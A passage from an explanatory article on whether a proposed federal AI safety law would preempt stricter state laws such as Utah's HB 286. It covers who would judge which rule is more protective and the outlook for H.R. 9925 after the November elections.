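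Some rules can't be ranked by strictness, because two legislatures could each honestly call their own rule more protective. For example, one law might require a developer to publish in full its tests of whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons, so that outside scientists can find mistakes, while another might require it to withhold the details so that nobody can use them as instructions.

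Unless Congress says otherwise, judges would decide such questions case by case. Congress could instead assign them to a federal official, much as the workplace safety act at issue in *Gade* lets the labor secretary approve state plans. That would be quicker and more consistent, but the official would answer to an administration with its own view of state laws. For example, the administration that called HB 286 unfixable might find very few state laws more protective than the federal act.

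Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Trahan's version may have a better chance than it did in the summer. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia plans to bring HB 286 back in Utah's next session. Section 9 as introduced would block most of the bill's public safety plan but not its child protection plan. Under Trahan's floor, Utah could keep the public safety plan too, but only if someone decided it was more protective than the federal one.
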